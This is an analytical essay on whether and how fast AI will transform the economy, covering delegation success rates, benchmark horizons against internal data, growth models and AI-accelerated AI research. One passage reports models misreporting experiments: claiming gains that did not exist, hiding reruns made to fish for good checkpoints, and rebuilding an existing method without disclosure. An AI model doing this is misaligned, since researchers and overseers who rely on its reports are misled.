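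Accountability determines who pays D. If a hospital has to pay for every mistake its software makes, it will want a very reliable system or a doctor who checks the output. A developer that agreed to cover the losses might persuade the hospital to delegate sooner, but the developer would then need to be confident of the error rate. Finnveden's view that accountability would not drastically raise the standard of reliability is plausible for shopping and copy-editing, where D is small, but much less plausible for medicine or payroll.

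### How OpenAI estimated the success rates

The 46% is an observational figure, not an experimental result. For the earlier figures in OpenAI's September report, an automated classifier, itself an AI agent, reviewed records of researchers' sessions and judged whether the agent they were using had succeeded. It also sorted the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would have taken, since most were never done by hand. OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and it updated its method for the November comparison.

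Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result substantially. If a fifth of sessions were unclear and the agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be from 37% to 57%. The clear cases are also likely to be unrepresentative, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a proposed experiment was a good idea. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, so the success rates mostly describe building, running and troubleshooting.

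Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that a change in these choices could account for some of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 72%, the overall rate becomes 46%, even though the agents have not improved.

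The bias can also run the other way. People who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides real improvement. OpenAI's September report describes its researchers delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found a similar change outside the company, among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. It reached 25.6% in the sample described in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A model made these time estimates too, and users who submit a long task don't necessarily get a usable result.

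Researchers probably don't give agents tasks that look hopeless, so the 46% is likely higher than the success rate on all research tasks of that length. That makes it a poor estimate of how much of a researcher's job AI could take over, even if it is a fair estimate of how often delegation currently works.

Anthropic's figure for the same kind of progress is not comparable with OpenAI's. It is a share of all the company's AI research and development work, whereas OpenAI's covers only the work that researchers delegated, and Anthropic's definition allows more human help. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while people supervised. The index weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

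In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this answer means that six people with agents would get as much done as ten without them, so each would be about 67% more productive. But the question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR found when it timed programmers.

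### Internal data against benchmark horizons

METR's graph of time horizons has become one of the most widely shared pieces of evidence about AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the horizon as the length of task that models complete with a given probability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and business people posting the graph with the implication that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. If the horizons carried over directly to real work, companies that use the newest models should see similar horizons in their own data.

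Naam made this comparison with OpenAI's figures and with Google's, which come from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate what the benchmarks would predict, he converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as the internal ones.

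Those first two ratios compare each company's data with its own models. Naam also calculated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available from any company on September 1. That is 133 times the central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing far more slowly than expected from the benchmarks, so the gap was widening.

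A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives similar results. If we again use three and six hours as typical lengths and draw a logistic curve through the two points for each month, we get these horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. They still agree fairly well with Naam's 12 minutes and his finding of slow growth. But the growth rate depends heavily on the reliability level chosen. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

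At 50% reliability, the gap between tests and real work is also smaller. METR's November update put the best models' horizon at about one 40-hour working week, 17 times the 2.4 hours for real work from OpenAI's data. If the horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on METR's tests, it would be about 15 months behind. If it keeps doubling every five months instead, the gap will grow to about 32-fold within a year.

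One of three objections that Naam lists from critics is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to get a result from data that does not contain it. By contrast, people have completed most of METR's tasks. Impossible tasks limit the success rate, and an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to that limit. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks, that would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about five. If 19% were impossible, the factor would be 38, more than the whole 33-fold gap that Naam found for OpenAI.

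This objection therefore greatly weakens the comparison at 80%, but weakens it less at 50%. If 19% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 4.2 hours, and METR's figure would still be more than nine times as long. A ceiling would also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon barely grew while its 50% horizon more than doubled. But careless mistakes that agents make on tasks of any length would explain it too, and an employer would have good reason to worry about those.

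Critics also questioned the choice of index. A high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index may come from mathematics and science questions that have little to do with completing long tasks, so converting the score into a horizon can add error, and a comparison with METR's own measurement suggests that it does. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve shaped like GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7.4 hours rather than 26.7. That is 37 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes, instead of 133 times. The gap is still large, and the curves of newer models may have a different shape.

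The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain some of the difference between 33 and 133, since the larger figure compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model from any company. It cannot explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam used OpenAI's own models for that comparison. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data detailed enough to test the objection.

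Part of the gap may also come from how METR and OpenAI measure the length of a task. METR's times come from people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, the same job will count as shorter in OpenAI's data than in METR's. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do unaided at work, but they could overstate it by a factor of anywhere from a few to more than thirty.

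### Field studies of programmers

OpenAI's data describe what happens after someone decides to delegate. To find out whether AI makes people more productive overall, researchers have to compare work done with and without it. METR did this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

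The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The delegation rule helps explain this. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so p was low. They had high standards and had to read the code carefully, so v was high. They knew their own projects very well, so H was low. A newcomer to the same project might have gained from the same tools.

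The models in that trial are now far out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and an estimated 4% less among new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considered these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the experiment likely underestimated its benefit. The refusals are some evidence that the tools had improved, although the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. METR has since looked at alternatives such as automated analysis of records from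 coding agents.

Companies can also count what their staff produce. In its September report, OpenAI found that its researchers were contributing code faster, and that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, but the company's computing capacity had also grown a lot, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI notes that the amount of code is easy to measure, but its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

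The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 is probably a poor guide to late 2026, because agents' success rates on delegated work rose substantially during 2026 alone. Even so, success on tests carries over only partly to real work. As benchmark scores have risen, agents have successfully completed more delegated work, but much less than the benchmark horizons would suggest.

### Observations that would show the gap closing

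The most useful new data would come from tasks that researchers did not choose for their agents. Each month, a company could take a random sample of all the work its staff had planned, give each sampled task to an agent first, and record the share of results that staff accepted without changes. If that share rose as fast as benchmark scores, choices about which tasks to delegate could not explain the rise.

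Companies could also find out how many failures are the agents' fault by having an experienced employee attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents had failed. If the employee failed most of them too, the critics would be right about impossible tasks, and we could learn little from Naam's ratios at 80% reliability. If the employee completed nearly all of them, the stagnation of the 80% horizon would reflect a real weakness in the agents.

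Finding the mistakes that a first check missed requires a separate audit, months after the work is finished. An outside reviewer could count these mistakes and add up what they cost. If that cost fell per task, less checking would be justified. Companies would then start to accept more work unread, and insurers might cover it at a price close to what they charge for human mistakes. Those decisions would be better evidence of reliability than a higher test score, because somebody would lose money if the work were unreliable.

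Randomised trials will be difficult while developers refuse to work without AI, but researchers can vary which model people get. If half of a company's teams received a new model three months before the others, nobody would have to give up AI, and the company could compare how many finished products each half delivered. The gap is closing only if the teams with the better model release more software that people use, as well as writing more code. Success rates should also differ less between kinds of work. A project would still need a person in charge if an agent succeeded 95% of the time at monitoring but only 25% of the time at writing inference code.

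## From automated tasks to a transformed economy

Even if agents could reliably do most paid tasks, the argument from task automation would still depend on its last premise, that the savings add up to a transformation. Economists who start from similar theory give estimates ranging from a gain of about half a percent over a decade to growth of more than 20% a year.

### Adding up the savings

The simplest calculation multiplies two numbers:

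productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving.

If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, costs across the economy fall by 0.75%. This raises total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, did this calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He began with research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI could save 27% of labour costs, or about 15% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of 0.7% over the decade. He lowered this to 0.55% because he expected AI to save less on harder tasks. Acemoglu still held to 0.55% and about 5% of tasks in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports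 in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

Two of these inputs are now out of date as measures of what AI can do. The 27% came from trials in which people used early chatbots and assistants for writing and customer service. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system that did a single task. A general model can now do many tasks without being rebuilt for each, and agents can finish some jobs that take a person hours. Acemoglu's total is a forecast of what firms will do within ten years, so it could still be right if they adopt AI slowly.

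He also objects that most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks, and he thinks very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". If he is right, the task-automation view and the general-intelligence view would imply similar dates for transformative AI, because automating tasks would achieve little until general intelligence arrived.

Other researchers have kept the method and changed the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Anthropic took a million conversations with Claude from November 2025 and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without AI. The average speed-up was 9-fold for requests that need a high-school education and 12-fold for those that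 need a degree. If those savings spread through the economy, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so this estimate is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's, but it is many times larger.

The 1.8-point estimate depends on a rather arbitrary choice. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the sample, because that cut-off reproduced an earlier estimate. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would raise the figure to about 5 points. Allowing for failed tasks lowers the 1.8-point estimate to 1.2 points, or to 1.0 using data from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic also left out future improvements in AI, which could make the gain much larger.

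### Bottlenecks

A lawyer spends ten hours on each case, five on documents and five with clients and in court. If AI makes the documents free and instant, she can take on twice as many cases. Better AI for documents can't raise her output any further, because the other five hours have become a bottleneck. In general, if tasks that take a share *s* of her time become *k* times as fast, her output is multiplied by

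1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If half of a worker's time goes to tasks that AI can speed up, a tenfold speed-up of those tasks multiplies her output by 1.8, and an unlimited one multiplies it by 2. Even these gains assume that she can find enough new clients to fill the time she saves.

The lawyer's tasks are complements because more documents are of little use without more time in court. The elasticity of substitution measures how far one task can replace another. It is zero if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as in her case, and higher if more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Acemoglu's simple multiplication corresponds to an elasticity of one. When Anthropic used an elasticity of 0.5 for tasks within each occupation, its estimate fell from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9, and also allowing for failures lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Bottlenecks between occupations,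 such as a shortage of builders that delays construction of an architect's designs, could lower it further.

The elasticity matters even more when AI can do most tasks. The table shows the largest factor by which automation could multiply an economy's effective labour if AI labour were unlimited in the automated tasks and all workers moved to the remaining ones.

| Share of tasks automated | Fixed proportions | Elasticity of 0.6 |
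|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 350 times |

Total output would rise by less, since factories, energy and computing capacity would run short first. But the table shows how people can agree that bottlenecks exist and still disagree about growth. The last few tasks matter so much because, with fixed proportions, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times.

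If AI could do every task, human labour would no longer limit output. At present, a country that keeps buying machines gains less from each additional one because it runs out of people to use them. But a company can run more copies of an AI worker by buying more computing capacity. Suppose an economy reinvests 30% of its output, and each dollar invested in machines and AI workers adds 50 cents to annual output after replacing whatever wears out. Output then grows by 15% a year until something that investment cannot increase, such as land, becomes scarce.

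### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this feedback. Investment makes AI more capable, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The *GATE* technical paper (2025) describes three parts:

- The first converts spending on chips and research into effective computation, which counts arithmetic operations and adjusts them for better algorithms.
- The second uses the size of the largest training run to determine which tasks AI can do. It converts the computation left over for running AI into a number of "digital workers".
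- The third combines people, digital workers, machinery and natural resources to calculate output.

An imaginary planner then divides the output between consumption and investment to make a typical household as well off as possible over time.

GATE assumes by default that AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, when the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and that automating every task takes 10^36.5 operations. The share of tasks AI can do reaches 20% a little under halfway between these two amounts, measured in orders of magnitude. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's 2020 model, so GATE relies on her doubtful assumptions about how much training long tasks need.

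As a rough calculation, if effective computation grows tenfold a year, AI would be able to do 20% of tasks by the end of 2029 and all of them by late 2035. That growth rate is close to the combined trends in hardware and algorithms that the technical paper cites. Epoch AI's range for the computation needed to do all tasks, from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, would put the later date anywhere between 2032 and 2040.

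Automation comes sooner in the simulations because the planner foresees its benefits and invests accordingly. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The default settings also produced 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. Epoch AI presents such results as consequences of the chosen assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

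GATE is more useful for examining how automation affects growth than for predicting dates. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks. GATE's default elasticity is about 0.6, as in the right-hand column of the table, so bottlenecks are fairly weak. Potlogea and Ho then assumed less favourable conditions, in which investors were uncertain about AI, developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and people whose tasks AI took over could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

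That result counts against confident claims that bottlenecks rule out rapid growth. But it depends on the assumptions that AI can replace people in physical tasks without extra equipment such as robots, and that firms use AI as soon as it is capable. Both assumptions make the modeled growth too fast. On the other hand, Epoch AI holds technology outside AI constant, so the model leaves out any growth from AI-designed drugs or materials.

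### Whether adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. They separate the invention of a method from the products built on it, the early use of those products, and the later stage in which people and organisations adapt. A language model is an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. Tests of the model do not show whether the editor is useful, and even if it is, firms may not have reorganised around it.

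Electric power is the standard precedent. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. Much larger gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work. A hospital that adopts AI may similarly have to change its records, its staff's duties and its rules about who signs off on a diagnosis.

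Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improving AI would escape these limits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model does not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years.

One reply is that AI needs less reorganisation than electricity did. An agent that can read email, use ordinary software and ask questions can take over some of an employee's work without the company rebuilding its systems. AI can also do much of the reorganising that is needed, such as connecting databases, rewriting procedures and training staff. If established firms are slow to change, new firms that rely on AI from the start can take their customers.

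How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs three years to adapt its software and procedures, followed by two years of trials and approval. If AI cuts the first stage to three months, adoption takes two and a quarter years instead of five. Better AI can save at most another three months, unless regulators change what they require. A company that sells online advertising faces far fewer delays and could adopt AI in weeks.

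Both sides expect AI's effects to start gradually, so slow effects so far do not settle the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. Past technologies are good evidence about AI that people use as a tool, but weaker evidence about AI that could run its own firm, because no earlier technology could do that.

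### Coordination between AI workers

Most benchmarks test one model working alone, whereas most production takes place in organisations. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, argue that this difference helps explain why AI has changed the economy so little despite improving so quickly. They distinguish competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (how well workers combine their efforts).

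Their main example has six coders and six writers. Each scores 9 at one skill and 1 at the other. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing).

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5, although none of its members scores above 1.8. A general model could therefore be more competent than every member of the firm but less competent than the firm itself. The weaker skill also limits competence under this formula, so the firm's competence would only double if its coding became unlimited while its writing stayed at 5.

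Imas and colleagues then add two coordinators who score 1 at both skills. They would come last on an individual benchmark, but they help the others work together, and total output rises from 165 to 182.

Coordination also determines how large a firm should be. Dividing up the work makes people more productive, but in a larger firm they spend more time in meetings and more information gets lost. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

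m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1,

where c is the firm's average coordination. The best size is 6 workers at a coordination of 0.75 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Human firms stay below 1 in this model, since people have limited attention and their own interests. Copies of one AI model might pass it, because they can share everything they know and pursue the same objective.

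The effect on jobs can be sudden. In one simulation, the AI's coding and writing skills stay fixed while its coordination gradually improves from 0.80. At around 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms made up only of people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. Coding and writing benchmarks would have shown no change over this period.

Current AI coordinates poorly, according to two 2025 studies that Imas and colleagues cite. In one, teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, depending on the system. In the other, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Newer models may do much better than the ones tested. Imas and colleagues also describe their scenarios as consequences of the model's assumptions and admit that the formula for output is somewhat ad hoc. Nobody has measured AI's coordination on their scale, and slow adoption could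 explain the small economic effects equally well. A direct test would give the same large project to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a model and check whether useful output per copy falls.

### The economy in 2026

In 2025 Potlogea and Ho pointed to investment commitments of $500 billion, such as OpenAI's Stargate project for AI infrastructure. That is about 1% of what all the world's workers earn in a year, which they put at roughly $50 trillion. Such commitments show that investors expect AI to be valuable, but not that it already is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it.

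AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does. A firm might pay $20 for work that used to cost $2,000, or spend heavily on trials that lead nowhere.

Productivity comes closer to measuring what AI contributes, but a modest contribution is hard to detect. Acemoglu's estimate implies an extra 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points of growth a year, which is too small to measure. An extra percentage point a year, as in Anthropic's estimate adjusted for failures, would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Even that would be hard to attribute to AI, because we do not know how fast productivity would have grown without it.

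Economists read the evidence differently. Syverson (2026) finds convincing gains in a few businesses but thinks it is too early to say whether AI is affecting the whole economy. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI in the official figures in March 2026, after a large upward revision, but that conclusion depends on the revision and could change with the next one.

In October 2026 Imas and colleagues saw no big effects of AI on employment, but they did see leaner start-ups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Stable employment does not show that AI is doing little, since firms often keep staff for a while after they need fewer. A fall in office jobs would be ambiguous too, because higher interest rates can also reduce hiring.

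### What a transformation would look like in the data

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. Economists who study "explosive growth" usually mean more than 30% a year, and a few years of that would clearly count as a transformation. Growth of 10–15% might count too if it lasted and came from most of the economy rather than from building data centres. Output would also have to keep rising while people worked fewer hours or produced far more per hour.

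Workers' share of income should fall if AI takes over most paid work and the income goes to whoever owns the AI. A small fall would be weak evidence of this, because the share can also fall when companies gain market power or profits rise in a boom. A fall of 20 percentage points in a decade would be much harder to explain without AI.

Such data would settle the question only late. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in the first year and its contribution doubles every year. For the first four years, the contribution stays below one point, and economists could easily mistake it for an ordinary fluctuation. By the ninth year, it exceeds 20 points. Statisticians also need months to publish figures and sometimes years to revise them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that even annual assessments would be too slow to guide decisions if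 transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

The delay is even longer for Karnofsky's condition about jobs. AI systems could meet that condition years before firms used them widely, and GDP growth would look ordinary in the meantime.

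## Automating AI research

AI companies could automate their own research without waiting for hospitals, banks and builders to reorganise. If AI did that research well, automating a fairly small set of tasks might soon produce systems that surpass people at most others. Transformative AI could then arrive before AI had taken over much ordinary work, and a forecaster who tracked only accounting, nursing and sales would not anticipate it. A forecaster who extended the past trend in general ability would also predict too late a date, because progress would speed up.

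The argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do the tasks that make up AI research.
2. Progress depends more on research labour than on computing power.
3. Each advance speeds up research by enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.
4. The resulting systems are also better at work outside AI research.

### Research tasks and research projects

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in a leading AI company's research and rated, from 0 to 5, how far it thinks current AI automates each. AI already does much of the engineering. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose training settings, select processors and run the further training of another model.

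Research also requires finding an idea worth testing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better post-training method. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

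On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown, the part of the method that counted achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have copied that part from existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its own write-up.

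The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

The comparison is harsh on the models, though, because it sets a single attempt by each against a human method that succeeded, and many human ideas for better training fail. To measure how far the models are behind people, Epoch would have to give several human teams the same budget and see how many came up with anything as good as SDPO.

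*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, processor time for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

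The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted pointed out many of the faults the authors later found and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

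Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, and models also struggled with the tests of judgement that Kinniment and colleagues describe. As of mid-2026, then, AI could do most of the engineering in AI research but could not run a good project alone. A company can still gain a lot if its researchers choose the questions and leave much of the rest to agents.

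### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

Suppose a project takes ten weeks. A researcher spends four writing code, three waiting for experiments to finish, and three planning and interpreting results. The table shows how much time AI could save.

| What AI speeds up | Weeks | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Coding, eightfold | 6.5 | 1.5 times |
| Coding, without limit | 6 | 1.7 times |
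| Coding, planning and interpreting, eightfold | 3.9 | 2.6 times |
| Coding, planning and interpreting, without limit | 3 | 3.3 times |

The three weeks of waiting limit the speedup to 3.3 times, however capable the AI is. Researchers can work on another project while they wait, but that doesn't help if the company's processors are already fully occupied. They can also run smaller experiments or choose them better, which would shorten the wait and raise the limit.

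Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this implies. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and extra code can partly make up for less of other work, each researcher's output rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83 times.

The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could not have used more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code is evidence against a strict bottleneck, if the extra code is useful.

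Some of the code written with AI may add little value. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Researchers also ask agents for tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa estimates a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times, assuming that AI makes code 1.83 times as long and speeds up unimportant code more than important code. His central estimate, which counts only the help from coding agents, is about 2.5 times.

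Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because it also uses computing power. In a formula that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If labour becomes 2.83 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research becomes only 1.77 times as fast. So the company could produce eight times as much code and still not double its pace of research.

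### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the total effect from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

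METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

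METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. People who saw the removed material were unsure how to interpret much of it. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but readers have to trust its judgement on the point that matters most for the argument about automated research.

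Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

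In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. This statement reflects the company's expectations, so it does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

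### Labour or computing power

To double the pace of AI progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra points out that better models come from better algorithms and more training computation. If the two contributed equally in the past and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour would have to become 2.5² to 3² times as productive, or about six to nine times.

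Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times. These numbers are far above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring. Newer models and help with tasks other than coding could explain some of the difference, but so could something other than AI labour.

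Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that the cause is more computing power for experiments. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more processors to test their additional ideas. Suppose that labour and computing power for research both doubled beyond their usual growth. By Greenblatt's formula, research would be twice as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. AI labour would then account for less than half of the added speed, which is also Tadepalli's conclusion. METR's finding about training computation does not rule this out, because experiments need computing power too. But Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so a record of what the company spent on experiments is needed to support it.

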